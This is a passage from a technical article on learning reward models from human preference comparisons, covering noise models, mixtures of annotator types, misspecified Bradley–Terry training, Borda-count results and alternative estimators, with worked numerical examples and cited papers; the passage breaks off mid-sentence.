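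An annotator who only names the best option can supply the same information. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) points out that, under the Plackett–Luce model, the reward gap between two options is 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of their winning probabilities. With β = 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give winning shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, each about 2.72 times the next.

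### Gap sizes come from the errors

An annotator who never errs gives win rates of 0% or 100%, so the log-odds are infinite and the answers reveal only the order of the options. Reward learning infers the size of the reward differences entirely from how often annotators contradict that order, and the noise model determines how this frequency converts into a difference in reward.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C beats D 94% of the time. Four noise models give four accounts of how much larger the second gap is:

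| Noise model | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|
| Normal noise (probit) | 6.1 |
| Bradley–Terry | 6.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with 10% lapse rate | 9.9 |
| Mallows | undetermined |

Changing β cannot reconcile these figures, because β cancels out of the ratio.

The data can only weakly test the curve that relates reward differences to choice probabilities. Log-odds add up in the Bradley–Terry model, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Normal noise predicts 89%. Even if an analyst knew the first two rates exactly, they would need about 4,000 comparisons of A with C for that difference to reach two standard errors.

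### Comparisons of trajectories

In robotics and games, people usually compare trajectories, but the reward is defined on individual steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of the step-by-step reward these comparisons can determine with unlimited data. A step, or transition, goes from a state s through an action a to a new state s′ and has the reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with each later step discounted by a further factor γ below 1. The noisy annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with returns in place of rewards, and the analyst knows β.

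Some changes to the reward leave every comparison as it was. The most important is potential shaping, which picks a number Φ(s) for each state and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

These additions cancel along a trajectory because each step subtracts what the previous step added for its new state. The return of an infinite trajectory therefore changes only by −Φ(start). If Φ has the same value k in every possible starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial potential shaping. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case.

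They also use the word "mask" for changing the rewards of certain transitions at will, which does no harm to the fit if those transitions never occur. Their results are:

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments | A mask of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories from a starting state | k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions |
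| Errorless order of all possible fragments | At least positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions; at most that mask and any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
| Errorless order of full trajectories from a starting state | At least k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Errorless preferences between lotteries over those trajectories | Exactly k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions |

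Noisy comparisons of fragments determine even the reward's additive constant, because fragments can differ in length. For example, the annotator may compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition. The comparisons also determine the reward's scale, but only if β is known.

When annotators order fragments without error, how precisely their answers determine the reward depends on the task. If the task allows both "step A once" and "step B twice", the annotator's preference between them shows whether A's reward exceeds (1 + γ) times B's. Many such comparisons can determine the rewards up to a scale factor, but a task that allows few of them may reveal little more than the order of the rewards.

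The noisy annotator's answers thus reveal more about the reward than the perfect annotator's. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal gap sizes. A probit curve of known width would reveal them as well as the logistic curve does, since it also rises steadily with the gap, but a constant error rate would not.

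Lotteries can reveal gap sizes without relying on errors. A person who finds B exactly as good as a coin flip between A and C has placed B's reward halfway between the rewards of A and C. Because the randomness is in the question, the analyst needs no noise model for an annotator who makes no errors. The analyst must instead assume that people value a lottery at its average reward, which is an assumption about their attitude to risk.

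Whether the remaining ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how the reward is used. In a fixed environment, noisy comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy. Errorless orders of fragments are not always enough, because when actions have random outcomes, the best action depends on how much better one fragment is than another. Transferring the reward to a new environment is harder. Demonstrations from someone who picks each action by the Boltzmann rule cannot rule out potential shaping or changes that keep each action's average reward the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that this second ambiguity leaves the learned reward of an action essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment changes the action's outcome probabilities. Noisy comparisons of fragments avoid the problem unless the new environment makes previously impossible transitions possible.

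All of these theorems assume that people judge a trajectory by its summed reward rather than, for instance, its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones.

Skalse and colleagues also show that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each determines something that the other leaves open. Bradley–Terry comparisons and Mallows lists of the same options do not meet this condition when β is positive, because the comparisons already determine the order. The lists can still reduce sampling error when data are limited. They would also determine the sign of β if the analyst could not rule out an annotator who systematically picks the worse option.

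### Two groups with known labels

Suppose two groups of annotators share one reward and the analyst knows which group each annotator belongs to. If A beats B 62% of the time in one group and 73% of the time in the other, the log-odds are about 0.5 and 1, so the second group's β is twice the first's, but the common scale of the two βs cannot be determined from these answers.

If the groups share a reward and both follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio must be the same for every pair, which can be tested. If both groups prefer C to D 73% of the time, the ratio for that pair is 1 instead of 2, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

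If the second group follows the Mallows model, it has no β to estimate, and its φ is unrelated to the scale of the rewards.

### Hidden random answers

The harder problem is a mixture whose labels are missing. The simplest version is the lapse model, with w as the probability of the choice process and random answers otherwise:

P(A beats B) = w · σ(β · gap) + (1 − w)/2.

Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. For small gaps, then,

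P(A beats B) ≈ 1/2 + w · β · gap / 4,

and only the product of w and β matters. An annotator who always chooses but is rather noisy looks the same as one who chooses more accurately but answers 40% of questions at random:

| Reward gap | w = 1, β = 0.6 | w = 0.6, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.800 |

Even an analyst who knew that the gap was 0.5 would need about a million answers for the difference in the first row to reach two standard errors. At a gap of 3, fewer than 100 answers would be enough. As the gap grows, the noisy chooser's win rate approaches 100%, while the other annotator's levels off at (1 + w)/2, or 80%.

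In practice the analyst does not know the gaps either, and a single pair can then say nothing about w, since a win rate of 77% could be a modest gap or a wide one with lapses. Three options are enough in principle. Write d for the lead of the better option, 2P − 1, and let A be the best and C the worst. The logistic curve then implies

w² = d(AB) · d(BC) · d(AC) / ( d(AB) + d(BC) − d(AC) ).

This derivation from the mixture formula is not a published estimator, and it holds only if the lapses are random and the other answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. With w = 0.6, β = 1 and reward gaps of 3 between neighbours, A beats B 77% of the time, B beats C 77% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. An annotator who never answered at random but had the same 77% rates for neighbours would prefer A to C 92% of the time, so the lapses are easy to detect.

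With gaps of 0.25, the formula is still exact but useless in practice, because the denominator shrinks to 0.002 while its standard error is about 0.017, even with 10,000 answers per pair. To estimate w from comparisons, an analyst therefore needs some pairs in which one option is far better, and has to assume that people lapse as often on these easy questions as on the others.

### Asking the same person again

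Another approach to the problem is to repeat questions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what an even split between A and B can mean when answers are anonymous and annotators must pick one. Every annotator may waver between the two, half may always prefer A and the other half always B, or nobody may have a preference and everyone picks at random because "neither" isn't an option.

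Forced choices from anonymous people fit all of these equally well. An uneven split is also ambiguous. If A wins 70% of the time, the data determine only that percentage. The share of answers with no real preference behind them can be anything from zero to 60%. Lasting disagreement between people, which Saravanan and colleagues measure as the variance of each person's average answer (coded +1 for A and −1 for B), can be anything from zero to 0.84.

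Two additions to the questionnaire remove the ambiguity, and neither can replace the other. An option to abstain shows how many answers have no preference behind them. Asking the same person the same question twice shows the lasting disagreement, because two different people contradict each other more often than one person contradicts themselves. The difference between the two rates is exactly half the variance. In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, a rule that used only those answers performed close to chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the model or ask further. With both additions, it became reliable. Saravanan and colleagues generated the data from their own model, so the simulations check the mathematics but not how annotators behave.

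The repeats also help to separate w from β, provided that w describes people and not single answers. Suppose a share w of annotators always use the choice process and the others always answer at random. If a chooser's average answer about a pair is m, then the crowd's average answer is w·m, and the average product of two answers from the same person is w·m². Squaring the first average and dividing by the second gives w, so one pair is enough, and its gap need not be wide. At a gap of 0.5, telling the two annotator models in the table apart takes about 21,000 repeated pairs of answers instead of a million single answers.

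If lapses are instead drawn anew for each question, people do not differ in any lasting way, and the analyst learns nothing about w from the repeated questions. The method also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type. People who remember their first answer would look more consistent than they are, and the analyst would mistake the effect of memory for lasting differences between people.

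### Hidden types with different rewards

Most published theorems about hidden annotator types concern people who want different things. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) model each person's reward as a weighted sum of known features of a reply, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between people. They aim to recover the distribution of weights in the population when each person answers only one question.

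Pairs cannot do this in general, as one example proves. Suppose half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. Their preferences cancel out in every pair, so each option wins 50% of the time. The same would happen if the opposing tastes were milder, or if people had no tastes at all.

Asking people to choose the best of three options can distinguish opposite tastes from random answers when pairwise choices cannot. Suppose half the people assign A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half assign −2, −1 and 0. Every pair splits evenly, but B is nobody's favourite and wins only 24% of the three-way choices, compared with 33% if answers were random. Opposite tastes cancel exactly in pairs because a person's chance of choosing one option departs from 50% by an odd function of the reward gap, but they do not cancel in the three-way choice.

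Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from earlier econometric work by Fox and co-authors. A single choice per person from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights if

- the distribution's moments do not grow too fast, which holds for the normal and most other common distributions;
- the options' features vary freely over a region that includes zero;
- the features that people see are unrelated to their weights.

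The second condition is hard to meet with text because the replies must vary separately on every feature that matters to someone. The alternative is to ask each person to compare many pairs, which identifies that person's weights directly. But the number of sufficiently different pairs has to grow with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

They also tested the idea on simulated users with three synthetic personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, choosing between phrases from a personality dataset. The researchers then trained a separate language model for each inferred type with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. For the two opposed personalities, the models' accuracy was 52% and 55% with pairs and 58% for both with three-way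 choices. For the third, it fell from 65% to 63%. Training on a large dataset with the true labels gave 71% to 77%. Three-way choices helped a little where the theory predicted, but part of the gain may come from each answer rejecting two phrases instead of one.

Pairs do not always fail to identify a mixture. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that pairs alone identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types over five or more options, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. Five options give ten win rates, and there are nine unknowns: four reward gaps for each type and the mixing weight. The paper wrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations, used algebra software to show that the system has a unique solution for one numerical example, and proved that the same must then hold almost everywhere. Two exactly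 opposed types of equal size belong to the exceptional set, and types that are nearly opposed would still be hard to separate with limited data.

Full lists are more informative because each contains several judgements known to come from the same person. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* shows that, for k types, there are always some cases that lists of 2k − 1 options or fewer cannot resolve. Three options are therefore too few for two types, while four are enough for any two different types. An earlier study had fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates, although resolving every case with four types requires at least eight options.

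Annotators do not always need to rank every option. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that, for two types and at least four options, collecting everyone's top three is enough. Top-two lists combined with comparisons of every pair are also enough, as are choices of the best option from every set of two, three and four.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that comparisons cannot determine the average reward across annotator types if they don't reveal each annotator's type. It also shows that a language model trained on such comparisons with DPO follows the options' Borda scores instead.

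### Hidden processes with one reward

When people share a reward and differ only in how they answer, which of these results carry over depends on whether the second process responds to the size of the gaps in reward.

The first case is two groups that both follow the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model but with different values of β. This includes people who answer at random, for whom β = 0. Mathematically, these groups are ordinary hidden types whose rewards are proportional to each other, so the theorem about lists of four applies in full. The mixing weight and the ratio between the two coefficients can therefore be determined, which resolves the confusion between w and β, at least with unlimited data. The theorem about three-way choices also applies if its conditions on the features hold.

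The result of Zhang and colleagues does not guarantee this. Two types that share a reward over five options are described by six numbers (four gaps, one ratio and the weight) instead of nine, so the set of all such mixtures has zero volume in the nine-dimensional parameter space and could lie inside the exceptional set. The formula for w above shows that pairs can still be enough when one group answers at random and the analyst knows it.

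The impossibility results mostly do not apply when annotators share a reward. The example of Chidambaram and colleagues needs people with opposite rewards, which a shared reward rules out. Averaging across types is also harmless, because the average of several proportional rewards has the same order and the same ratios between gaps as each of them. An analyst cannot tell whether a group with a larger β is less noisy or cares more, but both readings lead to the same learned reward up to scale.

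None of the mixture theorems covers a choice process combined with a Mallows process. However, the formulas imply that both processes put the better option of any pair ahead more than half the time, so any mixture of the two does as well. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the order of the options, whatever w, β and φ are, but it is unclear whether they also determine the differences in reward between them.

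Two patterns could help identify them. One appears in comparisons of options that are almost equally good. Suppose the ranking process gets every pair right 90% of the time and w is 0.6. As the gap between the options shrinks towards zero, the choice process approaches 50% accuracy, but the mixture approaches 66%. As the gap grows, the mixture approaches 96%. The value of w is twice the difference between those limits. Estimating the limits requires pairs at both extremes, and the analyst has no independent way to tell which pairs those are.

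The other pattern appears in lists. A Mallows process produces B, A, C and A, C, B equally often, so any difference in their frequency, such as the 16.5% and 14.3% in the earlier example, comes from the choice process. The six possible lists give five independent frequencies for four unknowns (w, φ and the two gaps). Lists of three might therefore identify this mixture, but having more equations than unknowns does not prove that the solution is unique.

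The results of Saravanan and colleagues apply to this mixture because they assume no particular noise model. If each person sticks to one process, repeated questions will show how much choosers and rankers differ on a pair, but not which group is which.

### How many answers an order needs

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. Alovisetti and colleagues calculate how many answers are needed to recover the order of the options. Their annotator follows a random utility model with independent noise from any log-concave distribution, such as the normal, logistic or Gumbel. The analyst only has to know an upper limit V on the noise variance. The ranking must be accurate to within ε, which means it may reverse two options only if their rewards differ by less than ε.

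The number of full lists needed grows in proportion to V/ε², apart from logarithmic terms, so halving the tolerated error ε takes about four times as many lists. The method splits each list into pairs and counts how often each option comes out ahead. An option's lead in a pair is its share of wins minus its share of losses. The method relies on a guarantee that if two rewards differ by ε, the better option's lead is at least ε/√(6V) or two thirds, whichever is smaller. For Gumbel noise with β = 1 and a gap of 1, the guaranteed lead is 0.32 and the true one is 0.46. The method stops when the margin of error for every pair is below a quarter of the guaranteed lead.

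With winner-only answers, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to V/(P_min · ε²), where P_min is the winning probability of the option that wins least often. The analyst learns how two options compare only when one of them wins, and poor options rarely win. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the worst option wins 9% of the time, so dividing by P_min multiplies the number by about 11. With ten options whose rewards run from 9 down to 0, the factor is about 12,800.

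Alovisetti and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can improve on either rate, except by logarithmic terms. An earlier analysis by Saha and Gopalan had found a much smaller disadvantage for winner-only answers, proportional to the number of options. It measured errors on the exponentials of the rewards, which are close to zero for poor options, so mistakes at the bottom of the ranking hardly counted. That measure may be more relevant for a developer who only wants the best reply. A reward model that also has to tell bad replies from terrible ones needs full rankings, or smaller sets in which the poor options sometimes win.

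These rates apply to an annotator who always uses the choice process. Random answers shrink every lead by the factor w, and the number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse of its square. For two options with a gap of 0.1 and β = 1, the lead reaches two standard errors after about 1,600 comparisons, or about 4,400 if 40% of the answers are random. If that 40% instead comes from a ranking process that is right 90% of the time, about 30 comparisons are enough, but almost all of the lead then comes from the ranking process, which carries no information about the size of the gap.

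## Theory: what a wrong noise model does to the learned reward

The identifiability results assume that the analyst fits the right noise model, but most developers train with the Bradley–Terry loss regardless of how their annotators behave. They may therefore be fitting a pure choice model to people who partly choose and partly rank. The learned rewards still converge as the data grow, but the differences between them can be wrong, and sometimes their order is wrong too.

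### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out the limit for any set of win rates. Let P be the rate at which A beats B in unlimited data, and let Q = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) be the rate that the learned rewards imply. Apart from constants, Bradley–Terry training minimises

Σ n(A, B) · [ P ln( P/Q ) + (1 − P) ln( (1 − P)/(1 − Q) ) ],

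where the sum runs over all pairs and n(A, B) is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, whichever option won. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the implied win rate. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, and a misfit counts for more on pairs that people compare often.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items and rewards between −1 and 1. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry win rates so that no reward could fit them exactly, without changing the closest Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached that model's reward, and its error fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error of the predicted win rates fell only from 10 to 7 percentage points, compared with 7 to 3 points for the unaltered win rates.

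A reward can fit the comparisons exactly if and only if each option has a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are h(A)/h(B) for every pair that people compared. The learned reward is then ln h. Equivalently, the log-odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three replies in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. The log-odds around this loop add up to 3 ln 2, so no reward fits exactly.

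Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. For each prompt, the winning reply is drawn from one distribution and the losing reply is drawn independently from another. A developer who writes good replies with one generator and bad replies with a second would meet this condition, and the learned reward of a reply would be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first generator to its probability under the second. If the good reply is an edited version of the bad one, the two are not independent and the model may not fit. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, since other data can have the same win rates.

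### The gaps learned from a mixed annotator

Take the mixed annotator from the earlier examples again, with w = 0.6, β = 1 and a ranking process that picks the better of two options 90% of the time. The better option then wins with probability 0.6 · σ(gap) + 0.36. If the comparisons contain no loops, Bradley–Terry training with β = 1 turns each win rate into a gap by taking its log-odds. The results below, like the later calculations with this annotator, are illustrations and not published findings:

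| True gap | Win rate | Learned gap | Learned gap divided by true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.799 | 1.38 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.888 | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.949 | 2.93 | 0.73 |

Small gaps come out much too large and large gaps too small, and no choice of β would fix this. The true gap of 4 is 40 times the true gap of 0.1, but its learned gap is only four times as large. The learned gap always lies between 0.66 and 3.18, however close or far apart the two options are.

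The ranking process inflates the small gaps. If the other 40% of answers were random, both gaps would shrink, from 0.1 to 0.06 and from 4 to 1.32. With the ranking process, a slightly better reply gets about half the learned lead of a reply whose true lead is ten times as large.

The distortion becomes visible when the comparisons do contain a loop. Let A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 89% of the time. The first two rates imply a gap of 2.76 between A and C, but the third implies 2.08. No reward fits all three rates, so training produces a compromise that depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare every pair equally often, the learned gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1.20. These gaps approach 1.38 if people mostly compare neighbours, and 1.04 if they mostly compare A with C.

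Dong and colleagues prove that a loop of this kind causes training loss that no reward can remove, and that the lower bound on this loss grows with the square of the mismatch in log-odds. They also show that more detailed features can expose more such loops, because a reward model has to rank two replies consistently against a third only if its features distinguish them. In their experiments on real preference data, an intermediate number of features often gave the smallest total loss.

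A developer can use the mismatch as a test. Given the 80% rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. If the first two rates are known exactly, about 150 comparisons of A with C are enough for the difference between 94% and 89% to reach two standard errors. A failed test shows that something is wrong with the model, but not that a ranking process is the cause.

### How the order can fail

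The learned reward can rank options in the wrong order even though the mixed annotator favours the better option in every pair. Suppose the true rewards are C = 0, D = 0.95, B = 1.9 and A = 2, and people compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C.

The gap of 2 between A and C becomes 2.08 in the learned reward. The two gaps of 0.95 between B and C become 1.34 each, which puts B 2.68 above C. The learned reward therefore ranks B above A, because training inflates both of the moderate gaps between B and C but barely changes the single larger gap between A and C.

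These comparisons contain no loop, so the learned rewards reproduce every win rate exactly, and no test on the same data could reveal the mistake. Comparing A directly with B would reveal it, since A wins 67.5% of the time. But a few such comparisons are not enough to correct the ranking, because training weights each pair by how often people compare it. If people compare each of the other three pairs 1,000 times, A moves into first place only after they have also compared A with B about 150 times.

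Sun and colleagues point out that language model developers typically compare each reply with only one other, so N replies give N/2 comparisons. Each reply is then connected only to the one it was compared with, and the reward model can place replies from different pairs on one scale only through features they share.

### Equal comparisons and the Borda count

Comparing all pairs equally often would prevent this kind of reversal. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. They assume:

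- a finite set of options, with pairs drawn uniformly at random;
- unlimited answers;
- a reward model that can give each option any reward;
- a small penalty on the squared rewards, which ensures that there is a single best fit.

This is because, at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, apart from the effect of the penalty. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so the option with more wins gets the higher reward.

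For the mixed annotator, a better option beats every rival at least as often as a worse option does, so the Borda count gives the true order. With all six pairs of A, B, C and D compared equally often, the learned rewards are about 2.6 for A, 2.1 for B, 1.1 for D and 0 for C. The order is right, but the gap between A and B is five times too large.

The theorem is less reassuring when people have different rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a chatbot helps high school students with college admissions, and its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content,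 so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it raises the average reward by 1.2, but annotators who make no errors prefer it in only 20% of comparisons.

The paper explains the failure with a formula. If people answer without error once the hidden context is fixed, the Borda count replaces each person's reward for an option with its percentile among all the options, then averages the percentiles. A student who can't afford college without the grant still can't rank the grant above the hundredth percentile. Using percentiles reduces the influence of extreme rewards, which hurts low-income students here but could be useful where a small group has dangerous preferences.

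The Borda order matches the order of average reward if the hidden context shifts every option's reward by independent noise from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape, as normal and uniform distributions do. The two orders can differ even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A wins a majority against both, but B has the higher Borda count because it beats C by so much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, when the context is hidden, comparisons cannot always determine even the order of average reward.

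They propose detecting the problem with a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each reply instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which half the labels are based on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The visible features explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward when they trained on each half separately, but only 53% when they combined the halves.

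An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. With one version of the method, scoring replies pessimistically, by the bottom percentile of the predicted distribution, cut this to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

Dong and colleagues report a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably reweighting the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss makes the learned ranking respect pairwise majorities.

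### Near-copies in longer lists

When annotators pick the best of three or more options, the Boltzmann rule also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fails when some options are near-copies of each other. Xu and colleagues analyse a population with two kinds of people and two kinds of reply. Each person assigns a reward of 1 to replies of their preferred kind and 0 to the rest, and picks at random among the replies with reward 1.

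Suppose 60% of people prefer the first kind of reply, and the list contains two replies of that kind, X1 and X2, and one of the other kind, Y. The majority splits its votes evenly, so X1 and X2 each win 30% and Y wins 40%. The Boltzmann rule fits these shares exactly if Y's reward is ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than that of X1 or X2. In pairwise comparisons, X1 beats Y 60% of the time, so the fitted reward for X1 is about 0.41 higher than for Y.

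Xu and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that each list's replies are drawn independently from the model before tuning, that all replies of one kind are equally likely, and that the reward model learns one reward per kind. The majority's kind then loses if its share of people is smaller than its average share of replies on lists that contain both kinds. The threshold is 66% for lists of four from a model that writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, so a 60% majority loses. The threshold for pairs is 50%, so the majority always wins.

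As the data grow, the tuned model stops writing the kind of response the majority prefers. This outcome depends on the training objective, in which the weight on reward grows with the dataset and the penalty for moving away from the original model fades. With a fixed penalty, the shift would be smaller but in the same direction.

The effect also appeared in a test with one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise replies and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. A simulated annotator, itself GPT-4, asked for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It picked GPT-4's replies in about 70% of cases, however many replies it chose from. After training on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70% of held-out choices. After training on lists of four replies, three of them from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50% because it had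 learned to prefer GPT-3.5's replies. The arithmetic behind this result does not depend on the use of old models or a simulated annotator.

Xu and colleagues suggest that it might be more robust to split a choice from a longer list into pairs in which the winner beats each loser. This would change nothing in the three-reply example, because Y beats X1 on 40% of lists and loses to it on 30%, so Y keeps its lead of 0.29.

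A ranking format does help in this case. If the same people rank all three replies and break ties at random, X1 ranks above Y on 60% of the lists. Splitting the lists into all their pairs gives X1 a lead of 0.41 over Y, and the Plackett–Luce model gives it a lead of ln 2, or 0.69. The bottom of the list shows that everyone who picked X1 also prefers X2 to Y, which the single choice leaves out. If a developer pooled rankings with choices of the best option from the same people, the two datasets would therefore imply different orders, and the mixing weight would determine which reply comes first.

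### Learning the order alone

If the size of the majority is misleading, a developer can use only its direction. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with one that counts the comparisons the learned reward orders wrongly. A narrow majority then favours the same order as a wide one, and neither is evidence of how far apart the two rewards are.

The method is meant to recover the order of the average reward when people have different rewards and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model. Its main assumption is that every pattern of deviations from the average reward is as common as its mirror image, which holds for normally distributed tastes. The majority in each pair then favours the option with the higher average reward. With unlimited data, the estimator recovers the right order for the pairs that people compare, if the reward model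 can represent the average reward and exact ties are negligible.

Bradley–Terry training can fail even under symmetry. In a counterexample from the paper, half the people put weights of 2 and −1 on two features of a reply, and the other half put weights of 0 and 1 on them, so the second feature's average weight is zero. When the differences between replies follow a normal distribution, Bradley–Terry training averages people's weights but gives less influence to those who answer more decisively. The first group is more decisive, so the second feature receives about 0.23 times the first feature's weight, while the sign estimator gives it zero weight.

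Without symmetry, the sign estimator can also fail. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 4. The average is −0.5, but the option still wins 52% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use cases of this kind to criticise standard training, but their sign estimator would also pick the majority's favourite.

The researchers tested both methods on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted each person's preferences between chatbot replies, and the researchers fitted a reward to those preferences and treated it as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the learned and the true average weights was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator. Standard training put 12% of pairs in the wrong order, and the sign estimator put 8%. The simulated tastes were not forced to be symmetric, which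 suggests that the sign estimator tolerates some asymmetry. But every simulated person followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiment did not test either method on ranking processes.

The symmetry assumption is unnecessary for annotators who share one reward and mix choosing with ranking, because the better option wins the majority in every pair whatever w and β are. The same proof therefore applies. If the reward is also a weighted sum of features that vary continuously, the order of all possible replies determines the weights up to a common factor. The developer would then learn the ratios between gaps as well, even from annotators who only rank. This information comes from the assumption about features rather than from the annotators' errors.

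Bradley–Terry training would find the same ratios if the feature differences followed a normal distribution. The calculation in *The Sign Estimator* extends to any noise curve that depends only on the gap, so a wrong curve would change the overall scale of the weights but not their proportions. This is one reason the four-option reversal may not occur in every dataset. With other feature distributions, or a reward model flexible enough to score each reply separately, a wrong curve can change the proportions too.

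The sign estimator needs more data for the same precision because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times for most statistical estimates. The estimator's loss also has no useful gradient, so Aouad and colleagues train on a smooth approximation.

For order consistency, Sun and colleagues train a classifier that predicts from a single reply whether it won its comparison. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. Their theory assumes only that annotators pick the better reply more often as the gap between the two replies grows, which is true of the mixed annotator.

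But their main guarantee is of little use for such an annotator. If the learned order agrees with at least 1 − δε of the annotations, with ε below 0.15, it agrees with the true order on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators are not accurate enough. The mixed annotator is right at most 96% of the time, so no reward can agree with more than 96% of the answers. This means δε must be at least 0.04, and the guarantee then covers at most 20% of pairs, while guessing would get 50% right.

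The classifier also has a weakness that Bradley–Terry training avoids, which is that it ignores the opponent. Suppose the options still have rewards of 0, 0.95, 1.9 and 2, but people compare A with D, B with C, and D with C. A beats D, the stronger opponent, 80% of the time, and B beats C, the weaker one, 88% of the time, so a classifier that can score each option freely wrongly puts B first. Bradley–Terry training accounts for the opponents and gives A 2.76 and B 2.01. In the earlier design, where A was compared with C and B with D, only the classifier would have ranked A and B correctly.

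In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the classifier generally did better than Bradley–Terry training, and its advantage grew as labels became noisier. Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The researchers used three open language models, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and an existing reward model as both the annotator and the true reward. For each test prompt, they generated 500 replies with the language model, used the learned reward to pick one, and measured how much the true reward improved.

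The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the classifier did better even though the other method had the right noise model. Its advantage must come from how the two methods handle limited and noisy data. The experiments don't show how either method performs when the labels come from a ranking process. Picking the best of 500 replies uses only their order, so a reward that kept the same order but badly distorted the gaps would score just as well.

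### When the gaps matter

The mixed annotator distorts the gaps between learned rewards, which can mislead a developer who averages rewards over uncertain outcomes. Suppose C has a reward of 0, B of 0.1 and A of 4.1, and the annotator compares only C with B and B with A. The learned rewards are 0, 0.73 and 3.66. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C otherwise has a true average reward of 0.41, about four times B's. Its average under the learned reward is 0.37, half of B's, so training would favour producing B every time. The policy is truly better than always producing B if the chance of A exceeds 2.4%, but under the learned reward that threshold is 20%.

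The usual RLHF objective, with its penalty, is sensitive to the gaps too. Its solution has a known form, which Xu and colleagues also use:

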